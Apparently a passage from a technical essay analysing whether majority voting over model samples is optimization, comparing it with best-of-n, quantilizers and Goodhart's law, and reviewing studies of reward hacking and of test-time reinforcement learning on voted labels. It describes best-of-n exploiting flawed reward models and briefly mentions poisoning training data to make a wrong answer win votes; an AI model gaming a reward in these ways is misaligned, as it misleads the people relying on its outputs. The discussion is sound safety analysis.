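The chance that one attempt produces and returns y is p̄(y) · L(y)/p̄(y) = L(y), which is never more than the average probability that the s safest models give to y. If a compromised model would write a harmful response but at least s other models give it zero probability, L(y) is zero and the method never returns that response.

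The method will abstain most of the time unless the safe models give reasonable probabilities to the same responses, which could be a serious problem for long texts. It needs access to each model's probabilities, and its risk can build up over repeated use. It offers no protection if all the models are unsafe. It will also accept a mistake if every model gives it a high probability, and such a mistake would win a vote too.

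## Whether voting is a form of optimization

Majority voting fits a common definition of optimization because it picks the answer the model gave most often in a pool of samples. Best-of-n, which most people would call optimization, instead picks the answer with the highest score. The difference matters because optimizing hard for a flawed score tends to find answers that exploit the flaws, while voting can move the output only a short way from what a single sample would have given.

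### Measuring optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to measure optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimizing. The optimization power of an outcome x is

OP(x) = log₂(1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x)),

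where P is the probability under the baseline. If the baseline would do as well or better one time in eight, the outcome has 3 bits of optimization power, and each further halving of that probability adds a bit.

The ranking has to be fixed before we look at the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion. If we decided afterwards that someone had been aiming for the sequence that came up, we would credit them with 30 bits of optimization.

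The choice of baseline matters just as much. A coin that always lands heads also gets 30 bits for 30 heads if the baseline is a fair coin. Yudkowsky points out that we don't need to say such a coin wants to land heads, because we can just say it always does. The same applies to a model that gives the same answer to a question every time.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Finding a one-in-a-thousand outcome scores about 10 bits whether it took one attempt or a million. The measure scores only what a process achieves, so the amount of sampling has to be counted separately.

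### Selection and control

Yudkowsky's definition covers very different processes, and Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides them into two groups. A selection process tries explicit options, gets feedback on each and then outputs one of them. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that proposes solutions one after another. A control process has only one path, and every action along it counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to correct its course but can't fly the route twice and keep the better attempt.

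Majority voting has most of the features that Demski lists for selection:

- The options are explicit, since every candidate answer is in the pool.
- Only the final output counts. A wrong sample that loses the vote does no harm beyond its cost.
- Each option gets a direct evaluation, although it is a count of matching answers and not a judgement of quality.

A selection process also normally scores each option independently of those it tried before, but in voting, an answer's count depends on the rest of the pool. Demski mentions objectives that depend on the search's own choices but sets them aside as an odd exception. In a plain vote, the dependence fades as the pool grows, because each answer's vote share approaches its probability p(a) in the answer distribution. A large vote is therefore a selection process that scores each answer by a noisy estimate of p(a).

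Voting differs from a powerful search most importantly because it has only one round, so it never uses the winner to produce better candidates. Demski uses the term "filter" for a process that only accepts some options and rejects others, and says that a filter has a limited ability to optimize because it doesn't iterate. Natural selection is much more powerful because each generation starts from the survivors of the last.

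Some voting systems add an element of control. A program that stops sampling once the answers agree uses the answers so far to determine whether to continue. Voting on every step of a long task involves more control, since each chosen step changes the position from which the next vote starts. Demski describes chess programs similarly, with playing a game as a control problem but each move chosen by searching among explicit options.

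Demski's essay also quotes a stricter definition, from work on optimizers that arise inside trained models. Under it, a system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A vote-counting program meets this definition too, since it searches the answers for the one with the highest count. A program that finds the longest word in a list also meets it, so knowing that a process is an optimizer in this sense helps little in judging how strong or risky it is.

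### How far a vote can move the output

Demski notes that selection is comparatively easy to measure because we can compare the output with a randomly chosen option. For voting, the natural baseline is one sample from the same model with the same prompt and settings.

Rank the answers by their probability under the model, since that is what a large vote maximizes. The modal answer is at the top, so the baseline does at least as well only when it gives the modal answer too. If the modal answer has probability p, returning it has an optimization power of log₂(1/p). (This derivation and the ones for small votes below use only the definitions, and do not come from a paper on voting.)

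| Probability of the modal answer | Optimization power of a large vote |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.2 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.05 | 4.3 bits |

The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. Ten thousand samples on a question with a 0.9 mode still gain only 0.15 bits.

We can also compare the whole distribution of outputs before and after voting. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this with

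D = Σ_a V(a) log₂(V(a)/p(a)),

where V(a) is the probability that the vote returns a. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* (2022), this divergence serves as the measure of how much optimization a procedure has done. The post notes that if we keep sampling until an output falls in a chosen set, the divergence is the logarithm of 1 over the probability of that set. A large vote has the same effect as sampling until the modal answer comes up, so the two measures agree at log₂(1/p).

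Small votes can't exceed this cap either, provided ties are broken at random. Comparing each possible pool with the same pool after two answers have changed places shows that voting never multiplies another answer's probability by a larger factor than the mode's. The mode's factor is at most 1/p, because no probability can exceed 1. So, for every answer a and any number of samples,

V(a) ≤ p(a)/p.

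### How far best-of-n can move it

Best-of-n has no such cap if the responses never repeat and the scorer never gives two of them the same score. Suppose we line up all possible responses by score and let u be the fraction of the model's probability that lies below a given response. One random response has a u that is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n values of u has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its divergence from the uniform distribution is

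∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The result is in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The table compares this result with majority voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which the model gives 60% of the time.

| Samples | Majority vote | Best-of-n, no repeated responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 31 | 0.26 bits | 3.6 bits |
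| 101 | 0.60 bits | 5.2 bits |
| Unlimited | 0.74 bits | no limit |

At 64 samples, best-of-n reaches 4.6 bits, and at 1,024 it reaches 8.6.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many samples we draw, best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which is a divergence of 1 bit from the model. In general, the divergence levels off at log₂(1/ε), where ε is the model's probability of giving the top-scored output.

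Both methods therefore have a ceiling. In a vote, the ceiling depends on the most common answer and is the lowest possible for any method that settles on a single answer. In best-of-n, it depends on the highest-scoring answer, which may be extremely rare. When whole responses are scored, nearly every response is so rare that the ceiling is out of reach.

Even best-of-n is a mild form of optimization, because its divergence from the base model grows only with the logarithm of n. According to OpenAI's post, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats of divergence before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. Small amounts of optimization can still be useful. A best-of-64 version of WebGPT, OpenAI's early web-browsing model, did better than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

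### Ranking answers by correctness

People usually vote to find the right answer, not the model's most common one. If we treat all right answers as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad, the optimization power of a vote depends on whether the most common answer is right. If a single sample is right with probability c, a right answer gives log₂(1/c) bits. A wrong answer gives zero bits, because every possible outcome is at least as good.

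The AIME problems that Komiyama and colleagues gave to GPT-OSS-20B show both cases. On problem 13, 17 of 85 responses were right and the right answer was the most common, so a large vote gains about 2.3 bits. On problem 30, 14 of 85 responses were right, but a wrong answer was more common, so a large vote gains nothing. A single response does better on problem 30, averaging 0.4 bits, because it is right about 16% of the time and gains 2.6 bits when it is.

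With enough samples, a perfect verifier would provide the full 2.6 bits on problem 30. The modal ceiling is the share of questions in a benchmark on which a large vote provides any bits.

### The argument that voting only estimates

There is a case for saying that voting isn't optimization at all. Here is the argument step by step:

1. Once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, the answer distribution has a mode, whether or not anyone draws a sample.
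2. Drawing samples doesn't change the distribution.
3. As the number of samples grows, the vote almost certainly returns the mode.
4. A procedure that only reports a fixed property of its source, with increasing accuracy, is estimating and not optimizing.

It follows that voting only estimates what the model already favours.

The three factual premises hold, except when answers tie exactly for the mode. But "what the model already favours" has to mean its most likely final answer. In the pencil problem, the most likely single line of reasoning ended in 18, while the most likely answer was 14. Voting identified 14 as the most likely answer, which a single response would not reliably do, because the probability of 14 was spread over several lines of reasoning.

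Estimating doesn't rule out optimizing, so this argument doesn't establish that voting isn't optimization. The shortest route between two towns also exists before anyone looks for it, and a program that finds it is clearly optimizing. If having a target fixed in advance ruled out optimization, best-of-n wouldn't count either, since the model and the scorer determine in advance which response has the highest possible score. Many optimization algorithms work by estimating which option has the highest value and returning it.

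A weaker version of the argument still holds. In best-of-n, the model generates responses and something else scores them, so the score can favour responses that the model rarely gives. In a vote, the model's samples are the candidates and also determine the score. The answer that would win a large vote is already the model's most likely answer in a single sample, so there is little to gain by searching for it.

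#### Counting every possible answer equally

Picking the right answer on AIME is worth about 10 bits against a baseline that treats all 1,000 possible answers as equally likely, but crediting all of them to the vote would overstate its effect. On problem 13, the model already gives the right answer 20% of the time, which is 200 times the chance of a random guess and accounts for 7.6 bits. The vote raises the probability from 20% to nearly 100%, which accounts for the other 2.3.

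The larger number is a fair measure of the model and the vote together, but not of voting alone, because most of it comes from training. If the model always gave the right answer, all 10 bits would appear to come from the vote even though it changed nothing, as with the coin that always lands heads.

#### Many small votes

When a system votes on every step, the total number of bits is the sum over the steps. If the right move has probability 0.99, choosing it contributes only 0.0145 bits. Over a million steps the total is about 14,500 bits, because a model that took one sample per step would get them all right with probability 2^−14,500.

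This objection is correct, and the result counts as optimization by Yudkowsky's measure, because unassisted sampling would essentially never produce Meyerson and colleagues' solution to the Towers of Hanoi. But the vote only removes rare mistakes, and each move it selects is one the model would usually make.

### Three test cases

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question once in a thousand samples and the same wrong answer 300 times. A majority vote over many samples will almost never return the right answer. A perfect verifier finds it whenever it is sampled, which happens 63% of the time with 1,000 samples and 99% of the time with about 4,600. Selecting an answer this rare takes about 10 bits of optimization, which a search with a good scorer can achieve but voting cannot.

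A vote can return an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled only if every other answer is rarer still. This would count as the same 10 bits of optimization, but it would take several thousand samples for that answer to be likely to appear more than once.

When no answer in the pool repeats, each has one vote. If the program then breaks the tie at random, its output is just another sample from the model, so the vote has done no optimization.

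If all 64 sampled answers differ and the program breaks the tie alphabetically, the vote becomes best-of-64 with alphabetical order as the score, which moves the output 4.6 bits towards the start of the alphabet. Bahuguna's use of this tie-break was mostly harmless, because 64 votes among four options seldom tie. On open-ended questions where the answers vary widely, the tie-break could influence the output more than the voting does.

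The same case shows why agreement methods for prose need separate treatment. Minimum Bayes risk decoding can choose a central response even when no two texts in the pool match, so the cap of log₂(1/p) on plain votes doesn't apply to individual texts. The best-of-n bound still applies, because any rule that returns one of n independent samples can return a type of response only if the pool contains a response of that type. The similarity measure acts as a score, and its flaws can affect the result more as the pool grows.

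A small amount of optimization can do serious damage if it pushes in a bad direction. Suppose a model's most common answer is harmful, and the model gives it 30% of the time and spreads the rest over many other answers. One sample is harmful 30% of the time, while a large vote is harmful nearly always, even though the vote has moved the output only 1.7 bits.

Voting can amplify rare harms much less than best-of-n can. If a harmful answer has probability 0.01 and the mode has probability 0.5, a vote can at most double the chance of the harmful answer, and a large vote brings it close to zero. Best-of-64 with a scorer that ranks the harmful answer highest would return it 47% of the time. Voting also suppresses harm that is spread over many different answers. If a model refuses a request 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of 20 equally likely harmful replies, 60% of its samples are harmful,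 but a large vote almost always returns the refusal, as long as the program counts all refusals as one answer.

### Goodhart's law and learned rewards

Goodhart's law, from economics, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's prediction of how people would rate a response is such a measure, and best-of-n makes it the target.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong. A model can produce three outputs, and a reward model scores each by combining its true acceptability with a spurious feature.

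| Output | Model's probability | True acceptability | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks useful at first, because it ranks A above B and those two make up 98% of what the model writes. But the highest score belongs to C, the worst output. The example concerns training on the reward, and we can work out what best-of-n would do with the same numbers:

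| Samples | Chance of returning C | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.40 |

A few samples help because they usually let the reward model choose A over B, but larger pools are increasingly likely to contain C. Majority voting almost never returns C when the pool is large, so it avoids the damage C causes. But it gains almost nothing in this example because A and B are tied and voting can't distinguish them, which leaves its average at 0.75.

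Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of humans. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimized against the second model, and tracked the gold score.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the fall in true reward to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and the highest-scoring response is often one that the reward model overrated. They prove that the average true reward of best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. They call this the "inevitability" of reward hacking, but the theorem establishes something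 weaker, since it also allows true reward to rise throughout.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found the rise and fall in accuracy with real answers in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They drew up to 512 responses per question from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and used a reward model to pick the best. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%, and on MATH-500 from 11.5% to 8.5%.

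The GSM8K result is the most convincing. The MATH-500 scores are suspiciously low, since Bay and Yearick got 27% on that benchmark with single responses from an even smaller Llama model. The prompts, the sampling or how the program read the answers may have lowered the scores, and the same could be true of BigBench-Hard.

Yu, Wu and Block reduced the problem by penalizing unusual responses. They trained a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal activity. It predicts poorly on responses unlike those in its training data, so they subtracted the size of its error from the reward score. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 samples.

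They also ignored the reward score and picked the response with the smallest prediction error. This scored 80.3% on GSM8K with 512 samples, far above the reward model alone, and 22.1% on BigBench-Hard. The method isn't a vote, because it scores each response separately, but like voting it favours responses that resemble what the model normally writes. On these tests at least, choosing typical responses was safer than relying on a weak reward model when the pool was large.

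A majority vote's benchmark score can also rise and then fall as n grows. The winner is still a common answer from the model, so the fall doesn't come from selecting strange responses that fool a scorer.

### Which forms of Goodhart's law affect voting

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Demski wrote with Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law. They start to appear in roughly that order as optimization power increases. Voting is exposed to some of them and largely protected from others.

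Regressional Goodhart means that choosing the highest measurement also selects for measurement error, as in the winner's curse. It affects votes with few samples. If ten answers are equally likely and we draw three samples, the winner has a vote share of at least 33%, although its true probability is 10%. More samples shrink this error in voting, whereas in best-of-n a larger pool offers more chances to find an overrated response. But more votes can't shrink the gap between an answer's popularity and its correctness.

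Causal Goodhart happens when we raise a measure that is only correlated with what we want. Agreement among sampled answers is often correlated with correctness, but lowering the temperature raises agreement without adding to the model's knowledge. Voting alone doesn't do this, because it doesn't change the distribution the answers are sampled from. The risk arises when someone changes the model or its settings to increase agreement, for example by training on votes.

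Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones, as with output C in the example. A plain vote is well protected because it picks the most common answer among the samples. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If very large gaps are not too rare, optimizing the measure can work against the goal.

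Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who benefits from gaming the measure. Voting offers some protection, since independent samples can't coordinate. But an attacker could plant a false claim in the model's training data or in a document that every sample uses, which could make one wrong answer common enough to win without fooling a scorer.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer deliberately limits optimization. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for AI systems whose goals people can't specify perfectly. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its probability under the base distribution. At q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

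A quantilizer makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If actions cause harm that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten one. Picking at random is very likely safe even if we can't vouch for any individual apple, while picking as selectively as possible could leave us choosing only among bad ones.

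A large majority vote is a quantilizer in this sense. Take the answer distribution as the base, rank answers by popularity, and set q equal to p, the probability of the mode. The top fraction p then contains only the modal answer, so the quantilizer returns it every time. The bound V(a) ≤ p(a)/p from above is the quantilizer's guarantee, and it holds for small votes as well. (The equivalence follows directly from the two definitions.)

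Ryan Carey warns in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that methods that settle on one fixed action can lose the guarantee, because that action may have almost no probability under the base distribution and do any amount of hidden harm. A vote also settles on one answer, but it picks the most probable one. Settling on any other answer would multiply that answer's original probability by a larger factor.

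Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) connects the idea to Goodhart's law. If a score overestimates the true value by at most 0.01 on average over the base distribution, an answer with probability 0.001 could be overrated by as much as 10, while an answer with probability 0.5 could be overrated by at most 0.02. So choosing common answers protects against errors in a score that is accurate on ordinary cases.

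The worst-case ratio is a better indicator of safety than the number of bits, because the KL divergence is an average. If a model learns to write a one-in-a-billion response 3% of the time and is otherwise unchanged, it has moved only 0.7 bits. A vote can also move 0.7 bits when the most common answer has a probability of 0.6, but it can't make any answer more than 1.7 times as likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that when the errors in a reward have a heavy tail, a policy close to the original in KL divergence can get an arbitrarily high reward and no more true value than the original.

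For best-of-n, the worst-case ratio is n, since a response can't be returned more often than it turns up in the pool. This agrees with the limit of a family of bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). Best-of-64 therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as a quantilizer that picks from the top 1/64 of responses. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that, in practice, building a quantilizer by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation for the few bits it gains, and that each gain in power weakens the safety guarantee.

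Unlike a vote, a quantilizer can benefit from an imperfect score. In the example with outputs A, B and C, a quantilizer that picks from the top half by reward (q = 0.5) returns A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time. Its average acceptability is 0.88, compared with 0.75 for voting and 0.84 for best-of-n at its peak. The average drops to 0.80 at q = 0.1, and at q = 0.02 the quantilizer always returns C. The benefit therefore depends on choosing q well, and no one can be sure of having done so without knowing the true values.

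The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, which for a vote is the model's own behaviour. A model that is usually harmful gets worse under voting. Carey also points out that the guarantee assumes hidden effects can only be harmful. If some rare actions have large hidden benefits, suppressing them loses those benefits, as when voting discards a right answer that the model rarely gives.

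Repetition also weakens the guarantee. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to the idea, notes that correlations between episodes can multiply the risk. In the million-step puzzle, voting makes each move at most 1.01 times as likely as before, but it makes the complete sequence 2 to the power of 14,500 times as likely. The guarantee is therefore nearly perfect for a single step but worthless for the whole sequence. Step-by-step voting protects well against a single bad move, but when harmless moves add up to a harmful sequence, it makes the model complete that sequence more reliably.

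## Agreement used as a training reward

Majority voting doesn't change a model's weights, but training on the results of votes does, which changes the distribution of the model's answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely, and the reward usually comes from an answer key or a test. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer key with the model's own majority vote. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing their answers.

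### The procedure and its gains

The method repeats these steps:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question whose answer is unknown.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the responses, and give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the weights to make responses with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. If all 32 rewards are equal, the question has no effect on the update.
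5. Go through the whole set of questions again with the updated model. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes over MATH-500 and 80 over AIME 2024, which is much smaller.

This table shows the accuracy of single responses before and after training, in percent. AMC is the school competition that Althoubi also used.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
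| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains from rewarding agreement are large in mathematics and small on GPQA Diamond, where wrong answers concentrate on a few plausible options. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH-500 with majority votes as labels, and it did almost as well as when they trained it with the real answers.

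Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) claim in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the trained model outperforms majority voting by the model it started from. They cite results for Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH-500, where a vote over 64 responses scored 66.4% before training and 85.2% after it. Single responses from the trained model also scored higher than the original vote.

Some of this gain probably has little to do with the votes. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 620, so the model may have learned to stop and state an answer instead of continuing until it hit the length limit. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

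### A toy update

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question with probability 0.45, the right answer with 0.35 and other answers with 0.20 in total. Suppose also that the vote always returns the model's most probable answer. Each round of training multiplies the probability of the voted answer by e (about 2.72) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Round | Wrong mode | Right answer | Chance that 64 samples include the right answer |
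|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.35 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 28% |

Before training, 64 sampled answers would almost certainly have included the right one for a verifier to find, but after five rounds of training they usually don't. Ordinary voting also discards the right answer in this case, but it doesn't change the model, which can still produce that answer in later samples.

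The same arithmetic helps when the right answer is the mode, because its probability then rises from 0.45 to 0.86 in two rounds. If training amplified the most common answer to every question in this way, it would raise the accuracy of single responses to the modal ceiling, which is the accuracy of a large vote, but no higher. Later users would need only one response to get the benefit of the vote.

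Unlike the toy update, real training uses a limited number of samples for each vote, so the runner-up sometimes wins. With 64 samples, the right answer in the example wins the first vote about 18% of the time, and one round of training would then put it in the lead, at 0.59 against 0.28. Real training steps are also much smaller, and they shrink as the samples come to agree, because samples that all agree get the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from.

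The most important omission is that all questions share the same weights, so an update for one question changes the answer distributions of the others and can change which answer is most common.

### Wrong labels and the rewards they produce

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of wrong voted labels rises sharply with question difficulty across MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. When Zuo and colleagues started training Qwen2.5-Math 7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of its voted labels were right.

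Yet 92% of the rewards in that experiment were correct. When the label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the model's responses on average, so a wrong label caused few responses to be rewarded by mistake.

When responses are rewarded for agreement, the errors are in the rewards that matter most. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 32 responses in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are right and four have other wrong answers. The 18 get a reward of 1 and the 10 get 0, so only four of the 32 rewards are correct.

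*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the update when each answer is a single token. If the winner has a vote share f, the raw score of its token rises in proportion to f(1 − f), and the score of any other answer with share s falls in proportion to s·f. In the example, the winner's score rises by 0.246 units and the right answer's falls by 0.176. If the other four wrong answers are all different, each falls by only 0.018. The right answer loses ten times as much as any of them because it was ten times as common. The four correct rewards, which penalize these other wrong answers, therefore don't help the right answer on this question. They can help only through the shared weights, by discouraging habits that lead to wrong answers elsewhere.

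Shen and colleagues tracked rewards while Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B trained on MATH-500 problems. Reward accuracy was 94.67% in the first 15 updates and 94.21% in the last 15, so the rewards didn't become more accurate as the model improved. In the last 15 updates, 82% of the errors were false positives, meaning rewards for wrong responses, and the rest were right responses that got no reward.

The results also suggest that training on majority votes can make a model stop producing the right answer to some problems. After Llama 3.1 8B trained with votes on 370 MATH-500 problems, at least one of 32 samples was right on 67.0% of the problems, compared with 91.6% when it trained with the real answers.

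### How early the outcome is settled

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through the training of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Across two mathematics benchmarks, the models could already solve 44.5% of problems, and training mostly made their right answers more consistent. The models got worse on 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before.

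The results depended heavily on the model. These are the figures for MATH-500:

| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Qwen3 4B lost little because it already answered 74.4% of the problems reliably, so its votes mostly reinforced right answers.

Lin and colleagues conclude that losses outnumber genuine learning by 31 to 1, but that ratio exaggerates the harm. It leaves out the problems on which the model went from sometimes right to nearly always right, and it doesn't show how large the losses were. Llama's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though more than half of the problems got worse. In Bahuguna's GPQA experiment, which involved no training, voting likewise lowered accuracy slightly on most questions and raised it a lot on a few.

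Lin and colleagues also found a short period early in training, which they call the extinction window, when the right answer could still win the vote. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama had lost or never solved by the end of training, the right answer won at about 58% of steps early on, but almost never in the last third of training. Some of this decline is expected because they selected the problems by how they ended. Still, the 58% shows that the right answer could win on many of these problems at first, so the final error was not simply the model's initial favourite.

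The flip rate can warn of a drop in accuracy without an answer key. Lin and colleagues define it as the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It rises while no single answer dominates the samples and collapses once one does, and accuracy visibly falls only after the collapse.

Hwang and colleagues studied this competition more precisely, in a preprint on much simpler tasks. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which answered with a single letter and no reasoning. They trained on each question until one letter reached a probability of 95%. In a subset of runs they continued for 300 steps, and the models never switched answers in the 1,792 cases where they had settled on one.

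Their theory explains why luck matters early. Each vote uses only a few samples (eight in the main experiments), so the runner-up wins some votes and gains a little. Once either answer has a clear lead, the votes keep widening it. If the two leading answers don't affect each other's scores except through the vote, the runner-up's chance of winning depends on

initial gap / √(step size),

where the gap is the difference between the two answers' raw scores. Smaller steps average over more votes, which favours the initial leader, while larger steps leave more to chance. In one illustration with two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time.

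In a real network the answers do affect each other, because changing the weights to lower one letter's score also changes the other letters' scores. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training and used them to simulate each run. The simulation was better at predicting whether the initial leader would win than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. This suggests using a small set of labels on the questions where the simulated outcome is uncertain.

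When 64 questions shared the same weights during training, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. The theory doesn't address whether the winning answer is right, so a change of leader can raise or lower accuracy. For the smallest Qwen model, a change to the runner-up would help on 113 of the 500 questions, where the initial leader was wrong and the runner-up was right.

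### When wrong labels cancel out

Sharing weights can also make training more robust to wrong labels. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B scored 32.7% on MATH-500 before training. Training on votes for the few AIME 2024 problems raised this to 65.5%, and training on MATH-500 itself raised it to 73.0%. About four-fifths of the gain required no votes on MATH-500 problems. Although many of the AIME votes were probably wrong, the model must have learned something general from them, such as how to set out a solution or when to stop.

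Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation for how a model can improve even when some of the majority answers it trains on are wrong. Training adds up the weight changes computed from each question in a batch and applies the total. If the changes from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the changes from correct labels point partly in the same direction and add up.

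They compared these directions by cosine similarity, the measure that Oh and Lee used to compare responses. For Qwen3 4B, among questions whose majority answer was right, the changes produced by rewarding the real answers had an average cosine of 0.022 between two questions. Between the errors that majority labels introduce, it was 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. Even a cosine of 0.022 matters over a whole batch. If each question's change has length 1, that cosine implies a shared part of length 0.15, and over 256 questions the shared parts add up to 38. The changes that 76 wrong labels introduce, if they have nothing in common, add up to only about 9.

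In the first batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76. The combined update from the batch still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question's own label, and the rest comes from the other questions.

Wilson and colleagues corrupted the real labels in two ways to test whether the rate or the pattern of errors matters. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction (a cosine of 1, within error). When they flipped 20% by a rule based on response length, the cosine fell to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine was negative, so training would have made the model worse. A few consistent errors therefore do more harm than many scattered ones, as they do in voting, but in training the errors must be consistent across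 questions, not just within one.

They also trained Qwen3 4B for 20 steps, once with votes as labels and once with the real answers. They tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which they deliberately included in training. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of these problems. After training on votes, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Of the problems where the majority was initially correct, 4.4% became wrong. This is good evidence that training on votes can raise the modal ceiling.

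But the ceiling rose much less than it did with real answers:

| Gain on MATH-500 after 20 steps | Votes as labels | Real answers as labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 responses | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

Training on votes produced nine-tenths of the gain for single responses but only a quarter of the gain for majority votes over many samples. The model therefore mostly learned to give what were already its most common answers more consistently, as in the toy update.

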